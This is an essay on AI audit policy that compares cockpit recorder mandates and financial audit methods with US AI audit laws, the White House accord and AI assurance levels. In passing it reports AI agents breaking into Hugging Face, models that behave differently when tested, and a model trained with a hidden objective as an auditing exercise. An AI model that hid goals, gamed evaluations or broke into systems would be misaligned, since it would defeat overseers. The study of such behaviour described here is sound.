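In 1963 the Federal Aviation Agency proposed that large airliners also record what their crews said. The airlines' association replied that the money would do more good spent on better data recorders, and that speech could mislead investigators. For example, a pilot might say that the approach lights were not visible, then see them a moment later without saying so. The agency's *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964) conceded that this could happen but concluded that recordings would usually help. The agency exempted some older propeller aircraft with only a few years of service left.

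The agency also gave airlines more time. They had asked for an extra 18 months, and one airline with 105 turbine-powered aircraft estimated that it would have to ground 31 of them to meet the original deadline of July 1965. The lost revenue would be about twice the cost of installing the recorders. The agency calculated from the airline's figures that the airline could finish the installation in 22 months, added two months for engineering, and moved the deadline to July 1966.

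Pilots had a different objection. Their union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), feared that employers and the government would use the recordings to punish its members. According to ALPA's *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004), the union asked in 1963 for a rule that would limit the recordings to accident investigation and keep them from the public. In Australia, the pilots' union saw flight recorders as akin to spying, according to the aviation law firm AvLaw.

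American pilots got part of what they wanted. The agency promised not to use recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but said it could not bind the courts. The rule did not mention discipline by employers. It let recorders erase anything more than 30 minutes old and let each airline decide whether to install a device for wiping the whole tape.

These protections proved too weak, and the union spent decades trying to strengthen them. In 1982 it helped win a law to exempt the recordings from freedom of information requests. Television news nevertheless broadcast the cockpit tape from a Delta accident at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, which outraged pilots. Two years later Congress passed stronger protections, but it still allowed people suing over an accident to obtain a recording if they could not otherwise get a fair trial. The union had wanted to keep recordings out of lawsuits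 and disciplinary cases altogether.

That history made pilots suspicious of cockpit cameras. In April 2000, the NTSB asked the FAA to require them, and the FAA referred the request to an industry committee. The Air Current reports that the committee found cameras technically feasible in 2001 but wanted privacy issues settled before any mandate.

At a public hearing in 2004, an official of the pilots' union ALPA said its staff had looked for unsolved US airline accidents from the previous 20 years and could not find one. *Cockpit Image Recorders* (Rapoport and Richter, 2005) argued for cameras and cited four crashes in which the NTSB thought images would have helped. Three of the four involved foreign airlines, so both claims could be true. One was EgyptAir 990, which dived into the Atlantic in 1999. Its data recorder showed that somebody had shut off the engines, but not who.

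The pilots' argument about accuracy also has some merit. In the Pittsburgh crash, a video might have seemed to show a pilot pressing the rudder pedal when a fault was moving it under the pilot's foot. But that is a reason to have good data recorders as well as cameras. Experts at the hearing said a camera system would cost only $1,500 to $10,000 per aircraft. Privacy seems to have been the harder problem. No US rule yet requires cameras on airliners.

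The latest dispute is over how many hours of sound cockpit voice recorders should keep. In 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where other aircraft were waiting. Its recorder kept two hours of sound and had overwritten the crew's conversation before the airline learned how serious the event was. The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders the following year. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) puts the extra cost for a new aircraft at no more than $5,209. Thirty-seven commenters raised concerns about privacy, and some said crews would speak less openly, which could make flying more dangerous.

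The FAA replied that it still could not use recordings to penalise pilots but had no control over what airlines did with them. It also declined to cover existing aircraft, partly because the equipment alone would cost about $582 million. Congress had already overruled it on existing airliners in a 2024 law. Operators must upgrade those airliners by May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, still wants crews to be able to erase recordings.

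| Equipment | First official request | Lasting requirement | Compliance date for airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recorder | 1941 | 1957 | July 1958, for high-altitude aircraft |
| Voice recorder | By 1960 | 1964 | July 1966 to January 1967 |
| 25-hour voice recorder | 2018 | 2024 | May 2025 if new; May 2030 if existing |
| Cockpit camera | 2000 | None | None |

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a cockpit tape may be internal staff messages about a model's test results. Investigators would learn a great deal from them, but employees might stop writing candidly if a court or an employer could use the messages against them. The pilots' experience suggests that a regulator's promise about its own use of the record will not reassure employees for long if others can also obtain it.

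### How much of the safety record is due to regulation

Airlines worldwide had about six fatal accidents per million flights in 1970 and about 0.5 per million by the late 2010s, according to the Aviation Safety Network, a private accident database. Passengers' risk of death fell even further. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated it at one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

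It is hard to tell how much of this the FAA caused. The agency took up its full powers on 31 December 1958, five months after the deadline for data recorders and two months after the first American jet airliner entered service. Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and jets fly above much of the bad weather. A comparison of accident rates before and after 1958 would therefore not separate the FAA's effect from the effects of recorders and jets.

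The switch to jets cannot explain most of the improvement since 1970, because jets already did most airline flying by then. Later jets were safer than early ones, but often because investigators had found out what went wrong in earlier accidents. In 1972, for example, an Eastern Airlines crew near Miami became distracted by a faulty indicator light and did not notice that they were losing height. Investigators used the flight recorders to find out what had happened, and their work on this and similar accidents showed the need for an alarm that warns of approaching ground. Engineers had invented one, and the government required airlines to install it on their large aircraft.

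Navigation is just as hard to separate from regulation, since the government built many of the beacons and ran air traffic control. Airlines did more of the work on training, including teaching crews to share tasks and challenge one another's mistakes. They also had a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes, but they still opposed flight recorders. An airline that pays for a recorder shares the lessons with its competitors, which may be why large airliners did not all carry recorders until a rule required them.

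Comparisons between countries suggest that safe flying takes more than modern aircraft. Airlines around the world fly similar jets, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk of death per boarding was more than 30 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. The safest group is mostly rich countries, which also have better airports, air traffic control and pilot training, so weak regulation can explain only part of the gap.

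Even in the United States, only scheduled airlines have the famous safety record. Private and recreational flying, which the FAA also oversees, is far more dangerous, with roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. Its rules are much lighter, its pilots are often less experienced, and many of its aircraft carry no recorder. Airlines still have fatal accidents too. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Preventing collisions between military and civil aircraft was one of the main reasons Congress had created the FAA.

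## How AI companies have responded to compulsory audits

AI developers have sometimes fought outside oversight, as listed companies did, and sometimes asked for it, as airlines did. Several opposed the first bill that would have made outside audits compulsory, and California's governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House to hire outside auditors.

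### How the first audit clauses failed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, and to publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. Much of the debate was about these other provisions, so it is hard to tell how much the companies objected to the audits in particular.

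Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He said rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it because it singled out models by size and cost. He thought a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that the law might give the public false confidence.

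One version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before Newsom signed it in September 2025. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, also required a yearly outside audit, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December did not. Opposition continued after legislators dropped the audits. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress.

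Both states now require large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but neither law requires anyone outside the company to check whether it follows those rules.

### The objections at their strongest

Opponents of a mandate can fairly say that AI auditors often lack definite criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and how little agreement there is about the main risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection to a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, finding no agreed way to evaluate whether a model could improve itself, escape human control, or even help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation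 (CAISI), the federal testing body, develop the methods later with the companies it would be evaluating. On these terms, a compulsory audit might be expensive and give legal authority to little more than an opinion.

Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by giving auditors an easier question, such as whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. Auditors can answer that largely from records, but a developer with lax rules could pass the audit.

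The concern about trade secrets is partly about theft. A thorough auditor would see training methods that cost billions of dollars to develop, and might need access to the model's weights, which a thief could copy and run. Every outside firm with that access is another target for a hostile government. A detailed report on a model's safeguards could also help people defeat them. Companies can redact what they publish, but the auditor will already have seen the full details. Accountants have handled confidential records for more than a century, though few of those records would be as useful to a thief as a frontier model.

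Cost seems a weaker objection for the largest developers. The main federal bill would require audits only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If each audit cost $4.36 million, the figure companies reported for their first year under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three audits would come to about 1.3 percent of that $1 billion. AI audits could well cost more. But the larger burden is probably that an audit takes up the time of scarce safety staff and could delay a release while competitors go ahead.

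Companies have a better case against a patchwork of state laws. A developer sells the same model in every state and cannot easily make a separate version for Illinois. If each state licensed its own auditors and wrote its own standards, a company might have to pay several firms to examine the same safeguards. But if companies defeat state laws by arguing that the rules should be federal, they face no rules until Congress acts.

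Smaller companies worry that a mandate would favour the largest ones, which can spread the cost over more revenue and have more influence on the standards. There is some evidence for the concern about influence. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies met officials at the White House about a voluntary framework for government access to new models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Exempting small developers from a mandate would address the cost but would not give them more influence on the standards.

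### What three states enacted in 2026

Illinois was the first of these states to require audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. The Act also sets rules on what auditors may see, how long companies must keep the results and what companies must publish. Developers must publish a safety framework, update it annually, and issue a report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

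California began by regulating AI auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, which would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. As the coalition describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to be audited.

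Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how to license verification organisations, and the coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

Illinois has created demand for audits before there is an established profession to meet it, while California is trying to build the profession first. The Illinois approach risks poor audits in the early years, when almost any firm with some technical staff could call itself an AI auditor. California's approach could leave registered auditors with few clients. The two would work better together if Illinois accepted auditors from California's register and their standards were compatible.

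### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal began as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026, soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the draft as building on the audit in the Illinois bill and greatly expanding it. Licensed verification organisations would have audited developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

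The audits drew less opposition than pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state ones. Mollenkamp reported in CQ Roll Call that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already faced heavy criticism. The House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some conservatives also objected, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called pre-emption a "non-starter".

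On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that it covers one part of the earlier draft. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, said in a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that he had supported the draft to develop a better bill.

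The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
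| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual audit of whether a company had complied with its own framework. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for companies to pass by promising very little. Companies would have to publish a redacted audit report and could pay penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer could pay its auditor, but neither could hold a financial interest in the other.

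Verification organisations would have a much harder job, because they would judge whether a very large developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. The bill defines this as the level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about that. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives assessors a reason to be strict, though it may also discourage good firms from applying.

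The thresholds protect small companies from the cost of an audit. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, said the bill covered only a handful of companies and would spare startups. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold almost nothing would be exempt from the audit, however dangerous its model was. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which looks like a mistake if training a dangerous model keeps getting cheaper.

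The bill would pre-empt less state law than the draft did. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has praised the bill, describes the provision as overriding new state laws, but Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the statutes it targets. The only state audit mandate now in force might therefore not survive. By contrast, the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 left state securities laws in place, and Congress did not override large parts of those state laws until 1996.

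OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment, although it had backed some state legislation. OpenAI had already argued for national rules in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, on the grounds that only the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The company also stands to gain from a law that replaces several state ones, and it could afford the audits more easily than most of its competitors. Its support still has some value to the bill's sponsors despite these motives.

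The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). At the end of that month, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse and President Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

The industry had also shown that it could still weaken a measure it disliked. Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary government reviews of new models allowed 30 days for each review, down from 90 in a draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributed the delay in signing to objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI.

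### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a short document also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, in which each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits".

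In the first layer, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all three layers and oversees the fixes.

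Anyone who has worked in a listed company would recognise the arrangement.

| Layer of the accord | Equivalent in a listed US company | Legal or exchange rule behind the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Internal controls over financial reporting | Managers must assess them every year |
| Internal checking team | Internal audit department | The New York Stock Exchange requires one |
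| External auditor or evaluator | Outside accounting firm | The firm must register with the PCAOB and follow independence rules |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee | The committee must appoint and oversee the auditor |

At least three of the signatories, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia, already use all four layers for their financial accounts. Jay Clayton may also have contributed to the resemblance. He is the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House's AI task force, and chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

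The accord has nothing like the rules in the right-hand column. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Its signatories conceded only that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The text reproduced by webindia123 also doesn't require anyone to publish what the auditor finds, so outsiders might get no assurance from the audit.

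Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that companies should police themselves. He said it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they were complex, and that law enforcement would catch people who misused them. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. There is a reasonable argument for self-policing. Developers understand their own systems better than any official, and they can change their controls in days, whereas a statute might take years. Companies may also cooperate more with an agreement they accept willingly than with a rule they resent.

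Other participants were more cautious. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Duball and Basu, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord has no penalties, so a company that relaxed inconvenient controls would risk little except its reputation.

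A more specific weakness, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or give an auditor so narrow a task that it excluded the main risks. Two companies could then both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter qualifications. But the objection is sound, and the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests shows that at least a basic rule is not difficult to draft.

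In early December the six companies agreed to dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards for those controls, and would aim to have held a first board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

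The New York Stock Exchange introduced its own audit rule in 1933, but Congress still legislated a few months later. If the AI companies hope to avoid a law, they may have a better chance, because the president who signed their accord also opposes legislation.

### What made resistance give way

In finance and aviation, visible losses such as those from WorldCom's false accounts and the Grand Canyon collision usually overcame resistance to oversight. In AI, OpenAI endorsed a federal audit requirement two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the accord followed two weeks later. The timing suggests that the attack had some effect. But the attack killed nobody and cost few people any money, and Congress still passed nothing. The attack also cannot explain why the Illinois legislature had already voted for compulsory audits.

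The commercial need for trust did more to encourage safety oversight in aviation than anywhere else. AI companies have felt less of this need so far, but that may change as they turn to the stock market. Basu reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety. Even if ordinary users do not press developers for outside checks, investors and business customers could. But they would mainly care about risks to their own money, so an audit that satisfied them might neglect harm to everyone else.

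The 1934 audit mandate was much easier to accept because companies were already being audited, whereas the first two flight recorder rules failed because they had no such practice to build on. AI is closer to the flight recorder case, because in-depth outside auditing of developers is still so new. It will be harder to argue that a mandate is impractical if the accord's signatories hire competent auditors and give them the access they need. But signatories that hire weak auditors could use the accord as a reason to delay legislation.

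Reformers in finance and aviation were already discussing changes before the decisive event. The FRONTIER Act could likewise be the bill already under discussion when a serious AI accident happens. Congress might then pass it quickly and with few changes, keeping thresholds that the Commerce Department would not be able to lower.

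## What a financial auditor tests, and what an AI auditor would test

The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors but did not settle what those auditors would test. Financial auditors have detailed rules for what to test and a formula for how much to check. Most steps in a financial audit have a rough equivalent at an AI company. The biggest difficulty in copying them is that accountants can express nearly every error as a sum of money, while AI auditors have no common unit for errors.

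### From signed accounts to an opinion

A financial audit starts with claims that particular people have signed. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company have had to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that as far as they know it contains no material untruth, and that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in internal controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Managers also sign a letter to the auditor confirming that they have handed over all relevant records. The auditor still needs evidence, but managers who have signed the letter cannot easily claim later that they misunderstood a question.

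The auditor compares the accounts with accounting standards, which in the United States come from a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. These standards specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. The auditor also breaks the accounts into smaller claims. A company that reports $10 million in unpaid customer bills is claiming that customers owe the money, that it has left no bills out, and that the customers will probably pay. Each claim needs its own test. Writing to customers can confirm that the debts exist, but it does not show whether the customers can afford to pay them.

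Auditors try to find material errors, not every error. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important in deciding how to vote. Before they start, auditors usually set a threshold in money, often about 5 percent of pre-tax profit, and lower limits for individual accounts so that small errors do not add up to a material one. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned them not to rely on a percentage alone, because a much smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides an illegal payment or keeps a company within a limit in a loan agreement.

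Next, the auditor looks at internal controls. A company might require one employee to approve each payment and another to make it. The auditor follows a few payments from start to finish to see how the system works, then checks whether a larger number were approved. If the controls work, the auditor can do fewer direct checks of the accounts, such as counting stock or asking banks to confirm balances. Both kinds of test usually use sampling, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account.

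At the end of the audit, managers correct the errors the auditor found, and the auditor gives an opinion. A qualified opinion is clean except for a particular problem, and an adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are unreliable. An auditor who could not get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. The SEC normally accepts only a clean opinion, so managers have a strong reason to make the corrections and hand over the records.

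### How much testing is enough

Auditors use the term "audit risk" for the chance of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material error. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, it depends on three things. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material error before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls will fail to prevent or catch the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests will miss it. An appendix to the PCAOB's older *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling* multiplied them, after splitting detection risk between two kinds of test. In its simplest form, the formula is:

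audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. The auditor sets inherent risk at 1, the maximum, and judges that the company's controls would miss a material error half the time, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 0.1, so the auditor needs tests with at most a one in ten chance of missing a material error.

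A simple sampling model shows how much work that takes. Suppose an error in 5 percent of the dollars in an account would be material. The auditor picks dollars at random from the ledger and checks the bill each one belongs to. If 5 percent of the dollars are wrong, each pick has a 95 percent chance of missing the errors, and the chance that *n* picks all miss them is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below 0.1 at 45 picks. The table gives the result for other levels of trust in the company's controls.

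| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Items to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trust in the controls) | 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 0.1 (strong controls) | 0.5 | 14 |

An auditor who does not trust the controls has to check about four times as many items as one who thinks they are strong. But control risk never falls to zero, and the PCAOB assumed that no internal control is completely effective when it illustrated the formula with the same 5 percent target and maximum inherent risk.

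The numbers look more precise than they are. Auditors choose the inputs by judgement, and many just rate each risk as low, moderate or high. Multiplying the risks also treats them as independent, which they may not be. For example, a manager who is desperate to report a profit may both weaken the controls and mislead the auditor. The formula is still useful because it leads auditors to do the most work on the accounts most likely to be wrong.

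### Why audits often miss fraud

A financial audit offers reasonable assurance, so even an auditor who follows every rule will sometimes miss a material error. Much of the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, and Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent gap between that belief and the more modest job that auditors accept. Accountants have argued about this "expectation gap" since the 1970s. Clearer audit reports can correct some of the misunderstanding, but part of the gap comes from auditors who fail to meet professional standards.

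Those standards do include looking for fraud. US auditors must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement from error or fraud. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the SEC, warned auditors against concentrating on error and overlooking signs of fraud, and reported that the agency had recently seen shortcomings in this work.

Fraud is harder to find than mistakes because somebody is hiding it. Random samples work well when mistakes are scattered through the records, but a manager can forge the documents the auditor will check. Two employees who are supposed to check each other's work can also collude. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied for years on documents from a trustee and the company instead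 of asking the bank directly.

In a 2024 study of 1,921 fraud cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that outside audits first uncovered only 3 percent, while tips uncovered 43 percent. This probably understates how effective auditors are, because many of the cases were thefts by employees that were too small to matter to a company's accounts. Audits may also deter fraud, which these figures don't measure. Still, an AI company that wanted to hide a dangerous test result would have advantages over its auditor similar to those of someone hiding fraud, and tips from its staff might be a better way to catch it.

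### The same steps at an AI company

An AI auditor would most naturally treat the system card as the company's statement and the company's safety framework as the criteria.

| Step | Financial audit | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Accounts that executives certify | System card or risk report | No executive has to certify it personally |
| Criteria | Accounting standards | Safety framework | The company writes its own |
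| Materiality | A sum of money | An error that would change a decision about the model | No common unit of harm |
| Controls | Approvals and reconciliations | Safeguards, monitoring and release rules | Little record of how often they fail |
| Sampling | Items from a ledger | Test prompts, tasks and logs | No full list of what users will do |
| Result | An opinion in standard wording | An evaluator's report | Wording and scope vary |

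The statement is the easiest part to copy. A system card already contains claims an auditor could check against records, such as whether the company ran a particular test on the version it released. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which resembles the letter managers give an accountant. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million, but it does not require any executive to sign the company's statements. Lawmakers could add that requirement fairly easily.

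A bigger problem is that an AI company can change the safety framework an auditor checks it against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. The new thresholds may well be better, but a listed company cannot rewrite the rules on revenue from one year to the next. When a company switches between permitted accounting methods and the effect is material, the auditor has to point this out in the audit report. AI auditors could do the same whenever a framework changes.

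Materiality is even harder to judge. California's law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is definite, but an auditor has no accepted way to convert findings into expected harm. The auditor might find, for example, that a model answered slightly more questions about viruses correctly than the system card claimed. Nobody can add a leak of customers' data to a small increase in the risk of a biological attack the way accountants can add overstated stock to understated debts.

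One way around this is to call an error material if correcting it would have changed whether the framework allowed the release. This works only if the framework has clear thresholds, so a company could avoid material errors by keeping its thresholds vague.

Sampling also works poorly for testing AI safeguards. In the accounting example, 45 checks were enough because errors in less than 5 percent of the dollars did not matter. An AI safeguard that fails once in a million requests would still fail a thousand times in a billion. To be 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 2.3 million requests in a row without a failure. Computers can run that many, but the result would hold only if the requests were a fair sample of real use, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to borrow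 from penetration testing, in which skilled testers search for weaknesses.

An AI auditor would also struggle to fill in the audit risk formula. Nobody knows how often a frontier model would cause a catastrophe without safeguards, or how often the safeguards would fail. A cautious auditor could set both risks at 1, but would then need tests that miss a serious problem no more than 5 percent of the time. No one can show that today's tests are that good, especially since some models behave differently when tested.

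Researchers can get some evidence on detection risk by planting a flaw in a model and seeing which teams find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could use the model only through an ordinary programming interface, without access to its weights or training data. One exercise is too few to estimate an error rate, but dozens might be enough, and they would also show how much deeper access helps.

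### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose expressing an AI auditor's confidence as one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rather than as a percentage. The levels differ in how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, some internal information | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take expert effort to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
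| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, documents and staff across the company | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, and continuous monitoring | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
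| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness but largely assume that the company is not deceiving them, while those at the two higher levels try to rule out deception. A financial audit probably falls in between, since accountants have to look for fraud but cannot watch everything a company does. If auditors stated the level in every AI audit report, fewer readers might mistake a three-week test for a guarantee.

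Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor could correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. A company could also protect its public service carefully but store the model's weights where a thief could get them. Financial auditors examine a whole group of companies together for much the same reason, because managers can otherwise move debts into a subsidiary that nobody checks.

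They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027, but considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. They described their cost figures as very uncertain and conceded that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

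The main weakness of the levels is that they measure effort and access instead of accuracy. An auditor with more time and access would probably find more, but nobody has yet measured how much more an AAL-2 audit would catch than an AAL-1 audit. A financial auditor, by contrast, can estimate how much a larger sample reduces the chance of missing an error.

Much useful outside testing does not fit this scheme. METR (2026) ran five tasks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days and published a summary in September. METR said the work was not meant to verify that Anthropic had complied with any of its thresholds, so it was a model evaluation rather than an audit of a claim.

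### METR's check of Anthropic's August report

METR has come closer to auditing in its reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. Anthropic let METR read an unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues count METR's work on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR (2026) then reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thought the report's own evidence was inadequate, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it wrote a second review for the revised version and published both reviews. An accountant would normally get the client to correct the error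 and not mention it publicly.

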